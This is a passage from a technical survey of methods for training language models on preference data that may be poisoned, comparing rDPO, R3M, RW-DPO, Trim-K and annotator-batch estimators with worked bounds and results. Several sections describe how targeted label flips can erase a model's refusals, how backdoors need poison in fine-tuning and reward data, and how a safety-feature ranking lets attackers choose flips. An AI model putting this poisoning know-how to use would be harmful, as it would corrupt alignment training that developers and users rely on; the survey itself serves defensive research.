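To see why this works, let $a$ be the loss under the correct label and $b$ the loss under the wrong one. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is correct and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)a - \varepsilon b$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is wrong and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)b - \varepsilon a$. Averaging the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, cancels the $b$ terms and leaves $(1-\varepsilon)^2a - \varepsilon^2a = (1-2\varepsilon)a$. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives $a$, the loss clean labels would have produced.

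rDPO's correction makes the estimate noisier. For log-linear policies and a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%. But more data eventually remove the error, unlike in the worst case, because the developer can calculate how random flips distort the loss. In a 2024 test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Its average sentiment score was 0.99 out of 1 with rDPO, the same as with clean labels, and 0.88 with plain DPO.

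When an attacker chooses which labels to flip, the correction can make the damage worse, because it strengthens the effect of every label, right or wrong. In the earlier slice of 40 correct and 60 flipped labels, an assumed $\varepsilon$ of 10% changes the effective weights to 37.5 and 62.5. The refusal rate at the optimum is then 5.2%, compared with 13.5% under plain DPO. With $\varepsilon$ at 30%, the weights become 25 and 75, and the model almost never refuses. This is consistent with *POISONBENCH*'s finding that rDPO gave little protection against triggered flips.

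### A correction for each example

A single flip rate cannot distinguish a suspicious label from an ordinary one. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead gave each pair $i$ its own correction $\delta_i$ in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) + \delta_i\big)$$

A large correction accounts for a surprising label without any change to the reward model. To keep most corrections at zero, their method, R3M, adds a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$ to each pair's loss. Training then alternates between two steps. The first finds the best correction for the current reward model,

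$$\delta_i = \max\big\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - [r(y_w) - r(y_l)],\; 0\big\}$$

and the second updates the reward model with the corrections held fixed.

R3M therefore caps each label's pull on the reward difference at $\lambda$. In ordinary training, the pull approaches 1 as the model disagrees more strongly with the label. If $\lambda=0.3$ and the model scores the rejected answer three points higher than the preferred one, the pull is 0.3 instead of 0.95.

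Bukharin and colleagues proved that the squared error of the learned reward is at most of order $s/n$ plus the usual sampling error, where $s$ of the $n$ labels are corrupt. This bound approaches zero only if the corrupted share does. The theorem also doesn't show that the corrections help, because it sets the penalty to the equivalent of $\lambda=1$ in the formula above, where no correction is positive and R3M is the same as ordinary training.

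The evidence for R3M is experimental. On existing human preference data with no added flips, Llama 2 7B trained with the DPO version of R3M beat its starting model in 64.1% of dialogue comparisons and 62.1% of summarisation comparisons, as judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. Plain DPO scored 59.9% and 57.7%. The closest experiment to an attack used three simulated robots and flipped the labels of the clearest comparisons. With 25% flipped, R3M's policies earned only 16–26% of the return obtained with the true reward. Ordinary training did worse on all three robots, earning 8–21%.

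### Weighting labels by reliability

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October, gave each label a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. If the current policy gives the observed label a probability $p_i$, their method, RW-DPO, replaces it with

$$w_i\,p_i + (1-w_i)(1-p_i)$$

When $w_i=1$, this is ordinary DPO. At a weight of one half the label has no effect, and at 0 the method treats it as reversed. Training starts with a normal DPO run, then alternates between lowering the weights of labels that the fitted model strongly contradicts and retraining. A penalty keeps a label's weight at exactly 1 if the label matches the model's preference or conflicts with it only mildly.

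Luo and colleagues also calculated how well any such method could detect flips. Suppose the true preference probabilities are known and each label is equally likely to be correct or flipped. The best possible guess about one label is then wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

where $d$ is the true difference in score between the answers. If 79% of annotators would choose the refusal, the guess is wrong 21% of the time. To find every flip among $n$ labels, $|d|$ has to be around $\log n$. For 50,000 labels that is 10.8, a preference so strong that about one annotator in 50,000 would disagree.

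Training can improve even when most of the flipped labels go undetected. The table shows how often answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model beat those of the same model trained with DPO on clean labels. The training data were 19,852 pairs, with labels flipped at random.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
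| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO lowered the weights of only 30–31% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the others. It also beat DPO on data with no added flips, so part of its advantage must come from something other than countering them. It may have reduced the influence of errors already in the dataset.

The theorems hold when a constant share of labels is flipped, but only if the first DPO run points in roughly the right direction. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that flips concentrated on one feature can prevent this. In the slice with 60 flipped labels, the first run would favour compliance, and the method would then treat the 40 correct labels as suspect, as trimmed likelihood does. None of their experimental settings meets the main theorems' conditions.

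### Guarding against shifted data

Distributionally robust methods minimise the worst average loss over all data distributions within some distance of the training data, without identifying which labels are wrong. They suit a developer who expects different prompts or annotators after release better than one who faces an attacker choosing which labels to flip.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, applied the idea to preference probabilities alone. If the data suggest that a share $q$ of labellers prefer the first answer, their method, DPO-PRO, trains against the least favourable share $p$ within

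$$|p-q| \le \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

where $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. With $\rho=0.1$ and an even split, $p$ can lie anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66, which discourages the model from becoming confident about a disputed comparison. But when a pair has a single yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the range shrinks to nothing. DPO-PRO is then identical to plain DPO, and a flipped label has its full effect.

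Even with graded preferences, the results were mixed. With 30% of preferences randomly flipped, Phi-3-mini models trained with DPO-PRO had win rates of 27.0–27.8% under a reward model, slightly below DPO's 28.2%. With 60% flipped, their win rates were 22.0–24.1%, compared with 21.8% for DPO.

### Trim-K

Yang and colleagues designed Trim-K (October 2026) for an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. It uses the earlier result that, in a log-linear policy, a flip shifts the gradient by the constant vector $\beta\,\Delta\psi$. The score of pair $i$ is the length of that vector,

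$$s_i = \beta\,\|\Delta\psi_i\|$$

Flipping a label reverses the vector but does not change its length, so the defender can calculate every score from poisoned data. Without identifying which labels are wrong, Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, where a flip could do the most damage, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. $K$ must be at least the number of flips.

Let $F$ be the average loss on all $N$ pairs with clean labels, $F_G$ the average on the kept pairs with clean labels, and $\tilde F_G$ the average on the kept pairs with the labels the defender actually has. The error in the gradient splits into two parts:

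$$\nabla\tilde F_G - \nabla F = \underbrace{(\nabla F_G - \nabla F)}_{\text{defence bias}} + \underbrace{(\nabla\tilde F_G - \nabla F_G)}_{\text{surviving attack}}$$

The defence bias is the cost of discarding informative pairs, which the developer pays even if nobody attacked. The surviving attack comes from flips among the kept pairs. If $\delta$ is now the highest score that remains, each surviving flip adds a vector no longer than $\delta$ to a sum over $N-K$ pairs. The total error is therefore at most

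$$\bar\Delta = \frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $s_{(1)}, s_{(2)},\ldots$ are the scores in descending order. The first fraction bounds the defence bias and the second the surviving attack. The theorem covers every possible choice of up to $K$ flips, provided that training stays within a limited region around the reference policy.

How far a gradient error moves the trained model depends on the curvature of the loss. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, a small error can move its minimum a long way. When the curvature is at least $\mu$, the trained weights and the resulting policy satisfy

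$$\|\theta_{\text{attacked}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}\| \le \frac{\bar\Delta}{\mu}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} \le \frac12\left(\frac{\bar\Delta}{\mu}\right)^2$$

after any number of training steps.

Yang and colleagues tested the method against the three attacks described earlier, each of which flipped 30% of 160,000 labels. The table gives the divergence from the policy that DPO learned from clean labels. "With penalty" means that training also penalised moving the weights away from those of the reference policy. WDPO and KLDPO are distributionally robust versions of DPO.

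| Method | Random flips | High-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K's best result, a fall in divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, comes from the test most favourable to it. The attack in that test flipped the 48,000 highest-scoring pairs, which are exactly the pairs Trim-K removes. Removing the same pairs from clean data also gave 0.018, so all the remaining divergence was defence bias.

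The targeted attack selected flips by direction rather than length, and more than half of them remained after trimming. Against this attack, Trim-K alone did worse than no defence. Adding the penalty reduced the divergence to 0.118, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130, so trimming lowered it by only a further 9%. WDPO and KLDPO ended slightly closer to the clean policy, but they diverged from it by 0.096 and 0.089 even with no flips, so most of their divergence was present without an attack.

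rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, where its divergence was almost four times that of plain DPO.

At lower doses, the defence could leave the model further from the clean policy than the attack alone did. In the smaller runs on 6,000 of Anthropic's pairs, targeted flips of 5% produced a divergence from the clean policy of 0.015 for undefended DPO and 0.039 for Trim-K with the penalty. The defence also roughly doubled the divergence, or increased it further, on the other two datasets. At 30%, it reduced the divergence on Anthropic's data from 0.120 to 0.071. Many of the backdoor experiments described earlier used doses of 5% or less.

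Choosing $K$ is another difficulty. With 20% of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues tried assumed values from 0 to 32%, and trimming without the penalty generally did worse as $K$ increased. They then selected the value that brought each method closest to the clean policy, but a real defender would not have a clean policy to compare against. Only 15 of the 36 selected values reached the 20% that the theorem requires.

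Trim-K also offers little protection when an attack targets a small part of the dataset. If an attacker flips 60 labels about one subject in a dataset of 50,000 pairs, setting $K=60$ removes the 60 highest-scoring pairs in the whole dataset, and none of these may be about that subject. A larger $K$ might remove some of the flipped pairs, but it would also discard more good data elsewhere.

These experiments used features from a small frozen text model and measured divergence rather than refusals. In the preliminary test with a small neural network, divergence was 0.213 with plain DPO, 0.297 with Trim-K, and 0.115 with both Trim-K and the penalty. The theorem does not cover such networks.

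### How loose the guarantee is

Yang and colleagues note that the curvature can be small, which weakens the bound, but they do not calculate its size. The following calculation, which is not theirs, finds the smallest value the general bound could take with 1% of labels flipped, $K$ set to exactly the number of flipped labels, $\beta=1$ and 384 trained dimensions, as in their main experiment.

1. Every removed pair has a score of at least $\delta$, so the sum of the removed scores is at least $K\delta$. With $K/N=0.01$, this gives $\bar\Delta \ge \delta\,(0.02 + 0.01/0.99) \approx 0.0301\,\delta$.
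2. The curvature $\mu$ is the product of two factors. One comes from the slope of $\sigma$ and is at most 1/4. The other measures how much the kept feature differences vary in the direction they cover least. It cannot exceed their average over all 384 directions, which is at most $\delta^2/384$. So $\mu \le \delta^2/1{,}536$.
3. Dividing gives $\bar\Delta/\mu \ge 46.2/\delta$. Since no feature vector is longer than 1, $\delta$ is at most 2, and the bound on the weights cannot be below about 23.1.
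4. Half the square of 23.1 is about 267, so the guaranteed limit on the KL divergence is at least 267 nats (the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural).

For comparison, the targeted attack on 30% of the labels moved the weights of an undefended DPO model by 30.7 and produced a divergence of 0.289. The guarantee for a defended model at 1% corruption therefore allows the weights to shift almost as much as they did in this much larger attack on an undefended model, and allows a divergence more than 900 times greater.

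A sharper version of the theorem uses the actual defence bias instead of its upper bound, but the defender would need clean labels to calculate it. Even if that bias were zero, the term for the surviving attack would keep the two limits at or above 7.8 and 30 nats, respectively. The bounds would be even looser on real data, because real features do not vary equally in every direction. With ideal data, the bounds would become informative at around 0.01% flips, where the smallest possible limit on the divergence is about 0.03 nats.

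### Inspecting the data

These training methods evaluate a pair by its label, its features or the model's scores, and none of them checks what the answers contain. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety-related content by examining reward models with a sparse autoencoder, which OpenAI's researchers also used to study emergent misalignment. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons and separated the models' internal activity into 16,384 features.

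Shi and colleagues then looked for features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o rated their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating. On 500 features checked, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time. A pair scores highly if its preferred answer activates more of the safe features, and fewer of the unsafe ones, than its rejected answer. The researchers report that discarding the lowest-scoring pairs improved the reward models' performance on safety tests.

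In principle, such a score could expose a slice of the data in which most labels are wrong, because flipping a label reverses the sign of the pair's score and the features come from the safety data as a whole, not just from the poisoned subject. But a low score can also mean that a labeller rightly preferred a helpful answer to a needless refusal, so discarding every low-scoring pair might make the model refuse too often. Attackers can also use the ranking to choose which labels to flip. Shi and colleagues flipped a small number of labels chosen this way, which greatly reduced the reward models' safety scores but had little effect on their scores for general chat.

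Filtering also depends on something in the poisoned examples looking wrong. In the attack on image models described earlier, every prompt, answer and label was correct. Some poisons published in 2026 got past every data-level filter researchers tested on them.

Another precaution is to get SFT demonstrations and reward-model comparisons from separate sources, so that no single supplier can corrupt both. This could help with PPO, since Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor needed poison in both datasets. However, Rando and Tramèr's attack succeeded with corrupted comparisons alone. The benefit would probably be smaller for DPO, where poisoned pairs alone were enough. There appears to be no direct test of separate sourcing, and suppliers that look independent may employ the same annotators or draw on the same public datasets.

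## Corrupted data that come in groups or from unequal sources

In most of the worst-case theorems described earlier, an adversary can corrupt any labels in the dataset, up to a limit. A malicious annotator controls only the labels they supply. If the developer records who supplied each label, they can compare annotators and limit the damage much more tightly.

### Comparing annotators instead of labels

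Suppose many annotators each label 100 comparisons between a refusal and a compliant answer, and honest annotators choose the refusal half the time. An honest annotator's share of refusals varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so nearly all honest shares fall between 35% and 65%. An annotator who never chooses the refusal is therefore easy to detect. To avoid detection, bad annotators have to stay within about 10 points of the honest rate. If they make up 5% of the annotators, they can then move the overall average by only about half a point. If the developer pooled the labels without checking who gave them, the same annotators could move the average by 2.5 points by never choosing the refusal.

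Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, made this idea precise. In their model, data arrive in batches of $k$ examples, such as one annotator's labels. An adversary controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batches and sees the honest ones before filling in the rest. Each honest batch consists of independent draws from a source whose preference rate is within $\eta$ of the target rate. Even with unlimited batches, no method can guarantee an error in the estimated rate below

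$$\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{2k}}$$

Papers on this problem often use the $L_1$ distance, which is twice the error in a two-way preference rate. If $\eta$ is also an $L_1$ distance, the bound becomes $\eta + \varepsilon/\sqrt{2k}$.

The proof applies the earlier two-distribution argument to whole batches, using two preference rates, just below and just above 50%, that differ by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2k}$. The probability of any event in a batch of $k$ labels then differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two cases. An adversary who controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batches can make up that difference, so the collection of batches looks the same in both cases. Larger batches make the underlying rate easier to estimate, so the difference an adversary can hide shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

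Disagreement among honest annotators can widen the gap between the two target rates. If all the honest annotators' rates are shifted by $\eta$ towards the midpoint, each target rate can be $\eta$ further from it. The two targets then differ by $2\eta + \varepsilon/\sqrt{2k}$, so any estimate is off by at least half that difference for one of them.

The table gives the resulting floor on the error, in percentage points, when 5% of annotators are bad.

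| Honest annotators' deviation (η) | Labels treated singly | 100 labels per annotator | 1,000 labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 10.2 | 10.1 |

When honest annotators agree, the floors of 2.6 and 0.18 points correspond to $L_1$ distances of about 0.05 and 0.0035. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of grouping, because the formula for batches is not exact. For an evenly divided question and 100 labels per annotator, a normal approximation gives a true limit of about 0.33 points, which is still eight times better than treating labels individually.

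Once honest annotators deviate from the target by 2 points, they cause most of the remaining error, and neither more annotators nor more labels per annotator can remove their share. The theorem assumes the worst case, in which all honest annotators deviate in the same direction, for example because they all misread an instruction. Independent deviations centred on the target would average out.

Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches*, found the same pattern for averages of vectors. The error from bad users shrinks with the square root of the batch size, but larger batches don't reduce the error from honest users' deviation.

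### Algorithms that approach the limit

Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm comes within a constant factor of the limit, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, and the proof covers only $\varepsilon$ below 1/900. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, gave the first algorithm that runs in polynomial time and nearly matches the limit. For two-way preferences, it compares each annotator's share of refusals with the median share. It counts small gaps as zero and squares larger ones to get a suspicion score. It then deletes annotators at random, with probability proportional to their scores, until the total score is low enough. Each deletion has at least a 95% chance of removing a bad annotator, so the method also loses a few honest ones.

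Its error exceeds the limit by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is only 1.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 5%, but the theorem's constants are large. With 100 labels per annotator and 5% bad annotators, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 43 percentage points, and a gap from the median counts as suspicious only if it exceeds 72 points. The method did far better in simulations. With up to 49% bad batches, it was nearly as accurate as an estimator that was given the list of bad batches.

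Fast algorithms may be unable to avoid the extra factor. Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, proved that a broad class of efficient algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data, cannot do better in general. Their method reaches the same accuracy, and disagreement among honest sources adds error only in proportion to the amount of disagreement. They also built a version that protects privacy by limiting how much any one person's data can change the result.

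### When grouping does not help

These theorems concern one overall preference rate, but an attacker may care about a small slice of the data. Assigning prompts to annotators at random provides much of the protection for a slice. In the earlier example of a 100-pair slice, an attacker had to flip 50 labels to produce a tie. If 40 annotators share the full 50,000 pairs at random and two of them are malicious, those two will label only about five of the 100 pairs in the slice.

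Comparing the annotators adds little, because each labels only two or three pairs in the slice ($k$ is two or three for that subject). A malicious annotator can answer the other 1,250 or so pairs honestly and have an unremarkable overall record.

If one contractor labels every pair on a subject, the developer has no honest group to compare it with. Qiao and Valiant note that useful estimation is impossible once half the batches are bad, because the bad batches can look like those of an honest majority with a different preference. A small set of labels that the developer trusts could show which half is honest. Hiring many annotators through one vendor doesn't help if the vendor alters the labels, since all the labels then come from one corrupt source.

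Bad labels spread thinly over many honest annotators are also hard to detect. Suppose a faulty or compromised labelling tool changes five of every annotator's 100 labels from refusal to compliance. Every annotator's refusal rate drops by 5 points, so nobody stands out, and the overall rate is wrong by the same amount. Aliakbarpour and colleagues proved a general version for vectors with bounded variance. If an adversary corrupts a fraction $\alpha$ of every good batch, the best achievable error is of order $\sqrt\alpha$, however large the batches are. When $\alpha$ is 1%, that is about a tenth of a standard deviation.

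Grouping also fails when one person opens many accounts and votes once from each, because each group then contains only one vote ($k = 1$). Even a large batch may contain little independent information. For example, 100 pairs derived from rankings of nine answers may reflect only about three separate judgments.

Some datasets do not identify annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and only MultiPref had annotator IDs. For HelpSteer2, the researchers grouped labels by their position in the list of annotations, so a group may contain labels from different people across prompts.

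### Sources with different corruption rates

A developer may have reason to trust some sources more than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, studied data in which example $i$ is corrupt with a known probability $\lambda_i$, independently of the rest. For values within a fixed range, the best achievable squared error is of order

$$\min_{t}\left(\frac{1}{N(t)} + t^2\right)$$

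where $N(t)$ is the number of examples with a corruption rate of at most $t$. Raising $t$ adds data, which reduces the sampling error in the first term, but it also admits more corruption. Using only the examples below the best cutoff is enough to reach this rate, up to a constant factor.

Suppose 1,000 labels come from a source with a corruption rate of 1% and 9,000 from a source with a rate of 20%. The average rate is 18.1%. A method that uses only this average can have an error of order 0.18. Using only the 1,000 cleaner labels reduces this to about 0.033, even though it discards 90% of the data.

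Chaudhuri and colleagues also derived weights that minimise an upper bound on the error. An example's weight falls linearly as its corruption rate rises, and reaches zero at a cutoff that depends on the whole dataset. In this example the cutoff is about 4.3%, so the noisier labels get no weight. If the cleaner source had supplied only 20 labels, sampling error would matter more, and the noisier source would get about 28% of the total weight.

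The theorem holds if each rate is estimated to within a constant factor, and a developer might get such an estimate from a source's past performance. But a source can have a much higher rate on one subject than it does overall, and a developer who set weights by the overall rate would treat the labels on that subject as nearly clean.

Sources also differ in how much data each person provides. Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, sorted batches into groups of similar size and found that the most informative group alone determines the best achievable error for a Gaussian mean, up to logarithmic factors. Without their privacy constraints, $K$ batches of size $n$ give a squared error of order

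$$\max\left(\frac{1}{nK},\ \frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}\right)$$

If 5% of contributors are corrupt, 500 annotators with 1,000 labels each would give an error of order 0.0016 standard deviations. Ten million users with one vote each would supply twenty times as much data, but the error would be of order 0.05 standard deviations, about thirty times as large. A company that trains on user votes may therefore gain little robustness from the number of votes.

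### Annotators who misstate their preferences

A labeller who cares about the finished model may exaggerate their preferences without wanting to damage it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked whether a training method can be strategyproof, meaning that honesty is each labeller's best choice. They showed that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof.

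One of their examples has two labellers and two possible answers. Suppose the first labeller values only detail and the second only caution. Answer A scores 0.5 on each quality, and answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. If both labellers are honest, A has the higher total value, 1 against 0.75. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses B. The first labeller gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

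In the worst case, one strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. With $m$ labellers, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one in which no labeller can gain by misreporting preferences, can end up with only $1/m$ of the best achievable total value. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed labeller or always choose between the same two options.

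Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise. Their method estimates each labeller's reward weights separately and takes the median of each weight across labellers. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, lying gains a labeller at most an amount of order

$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$$

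where $\kappa$ is larger when the labeller's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. The comparisons have to cover every policy that a lie might produce, which is more than most guarantees for learning from preferences require.

The guarantee also assumes that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently. The example with detail and caution does not meet this assumption, because the answer with more detail has less caution. Developers face similar trade-offs between helpfulness and refusal, so the theorem may not cover the cases where labellers have the most reason to lie.

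Labellers' opportunity to cheat depends partly on whether they can exaggerate how strongly they feel. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a mild preference will sometimes choose the answer they like less, so always choosing the one they prefer makes the preference look stronger. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if labellers can misstate only the direction of a preference, RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that limits, but does not rule out, gains from lying. All these results are theoretical and don't show how often real labellers misreport their preferences.

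### Sincere minorities that look like attackers

A method that removes annotators far from the median cannot distinguish saboteurs from people who sincerely hold unusual views. The untrusted-batch model assumes that every honest annotator is within $\eta$ of the target. If a tenth of annotators honestly apply a stricter standard of harm, the developer must choose either a large $\eta$, which weakens the guarantee, or a small one, which classifies those annotators as bad.

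*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* modelled the rules that demographic groups seemed to apply when judging safety. Most groups had rules that marked as unsafe some examples that the majority had labelled safe. A model trained on the majority labels would not learn those rules.

Taking the median has a similar effect even when no labellers are removed. If 60% of labellers give caution no weight and 40% give it a weight of 1, the average weight is 0.4 but the median is 0. The median doesn't change with the size of the minority's weights, which protects it from exaggeration but also removes a sincere minority's preference from the result.

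Filtering out inconsistent annotators may be fairer than filtering out those who disagree with others, since someone can hold an unusual view consistently, but it can also change the labels considerably. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The paper interprets much of the inconsistency as a sign that people had no settled opinion, in which case removing it could improve the data. A careful attacker could still pass a consistency filter by giving the same false answer every time.

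More labels per example would help to separate mistakes from real differences. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines hate-speech data with three annotators per post and acknowledges that a 2–1 split could mean that one person either had a different standard or misread the post. With more annotators and some information about their backgrounds, a developer could check whether the same people disagree in the same way across many posts. A coordinated attack could produce the same pattern as a shared value, so the developer would also need other evidence, such as how the annotators were recruited or how they explain their choices.

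Every RLHF pipeline involves choices such as whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected responses, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). The paper finds that existing pipelines handle such choices very differently, and that their technical reports often explain them only partly or not at all.

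## Corrupted data in which each example depends on earlier ones

The theorems about batches assume that an honest annotator's labels are independent, but real labels often aren't. An annotator may become stricter after reading several disturbing answers, and the turns of one conversation share a subject and a user. Training in repeated rounds creates a stronger dependence, because the model's current behaviour determines which answers people compare next.

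### Mixing time

Suppose an annotator alternates between a strict mood, in which they always prefer the refusal, and a lenient mood, in which they never do. The mood has a 5% chance of changing after each label. In the long run, the annotator prefers the refusal in half of the comparisons, but labels close together usually agree.

This is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Its mixing time measures how long the starting state continues to matter. Let $d(t)$ be the total variation distance between the distribution of the state $t$ steps later and the long-run distribution, for the worst starting state. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, use the standard definition

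$$\tau_{\text{mix}} = \min\{t : d(t) \le 1/4\}$$

In the example, $d(t) = 0.9^t/2$, so the mixing time is 7 labels. If the mood changed after only 1% of labels, the mixing time would be 35 labels.

Correlated labels carry less information than independent ones. With a 5% chance of a change from one label to the next, averaging 10,000 labels from this annotator is about as accurate as averaging 530 independent ones.

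### Averages within blocks

The median of means is a common way to handle both dependence and outliers. It divides the data into $K$ consecutive blocks of $B$ examples, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. Averaging over long blocks smooths out short-term swings, and a minority of extreme blocks has little effect on the median.

If values have no fixed limits, one bad example can spoil a whole block. With $B$ examples per block, an attacker can spoil half the blocks by placing one bad example in each, which corrupts $1/(2B)$ of the data. That share is half when $B=1$ and 0.5% when $B=100$. Random placement is less efficient because some bad examples land in the same block, but corrupting a random 1% of the data would still hit about 63% of blocks of 100. Data that mixes more slowly needs longer blocks, so the estimator can tolerate less corruption.

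Lovas and Tukora (2026), in *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means*, published in October, give an exact bound. They measure dependence with a coefficient $\alpha(m)$, the largest value of $|P(G\cap H) - P(G)P(H)|$ for an event $G$ up to some moment and an event $H$ at least $m$ steps later. The probability that the estimate misses the true mean by $a$ or more is at most

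$$4\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta K}{7q}\log\!\left(1+\frac{2\Delta K}{7(K+q)}\right)\right) + \frac{28}{\Delta}\,\alpha(qB)$$

for any whole number $q$ above 1 and up to $2K\Delta/7$. The margin $\Delta$ is

$$\Delta = \frac12 - \frac{n_o}{K} - e_B$$

where $n_o$ is the number of blocks that contain corrupted examples and $e_B$ bounds the probability that a clean block misses by $a$ or more. Corruption does not add a separate error term. It uses up the margin, and the guarantee disappears when $\Delta$ reaches zero. The tolerated share of corrupted examples is therefore below $(1/2 - e_B)/B$, which confirms the reasoning about spoiled blocks.

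For the moody annotator and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, another bound in the paper gives $e_B = 475/B$. The tolerated share of corrupted data is then largest at a block length of 1,900, where it is 0.013%. For independent labels, $e_B$ would be $25/B$, and the largest tolerated share would be 0.25%, 19 times as large, at a block length of 100.

These figures are far too pessimistic for yes-or-no labels, because one flip changes the average of 1,900 labels by only 0.05 percentage points. The theorem still treats the block as unusable, which makes more sense for gradients or for scores without a fixed scale.

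### Random corruption is easier to handle

Maity and Mitra's theorem has no such penalty for long blocks. Their estimator first keeps only every $\tau$-th example, with $\tau = \lceil \tau_{\text{mix}}\log_2(6N/\delta)\rceil$ for $N$ examples, so that the remaining ones are nearly independent. It then sorts these into buckets and takes the median of the bucket averages. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

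$$c\,\max\{\psi,\rho\}\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{N}\log\frac{N}{\delta}}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\psi$ limits the average value in any state and $\rho$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The mixing time appears only in the second term, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

The method uses small buckets. At $\varepsilon=1\%$, a bucket holds at most eight examples, so only about 8% of buckets contain a corrupted one. Averages of so few examples are noisy, and this noise is the source of the $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

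The theorem also assumes Huber contamination, in which the attacker cannot choose which examples to corrupt, so thinning the data leaves the corrupted share about the same. An attacker who could choose positions would corrupt only the examples that the estimator keeps. Even under this assumption, the theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most $1/48$, or about 2%. With 1% corruption, a mixing time of 7 and $\delta=1\%$, it also requires nearly three million examples.

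*Robust estimation for ergodic Markovian processes* (Lecestre, 2023) avoids both the block-length penalty and the waste of data. The method splits the data into interleaved subsets, each made of widely spaced examples, fits a robust estimate to each subset and combines the results. Corruption adds an error proportional to the corrupted share of the whole dataset, even if the attacker chooses which positions to corrupt in advance. But the corrupted values must be independent of the clean data. The error is also measured in squared Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1, and the constants are so large that the bound can exceed 1 once about 0.17% of examples are corrupt.

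Someone who interferes with a conversation in progress knows only what has been said so far. *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing* (2026) uses a contamination model of this kind, in which samples are corrupted at random and each false value can depend only on earlier samples. At a corruption rate of 1%, its robust estimator estimates the standard deviation of Gaussian data to within 5% from about 120,000 samples.

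### Changing the process itself

All these attackers alter recorded values but leave the underlying process alone. Interfering with the process can do more damage. If a misleading instruction reduced the annotator's probability of leaving the lenient mood from 5% to zero, the long-run share of refusals preferred would fall from 50% to zero.

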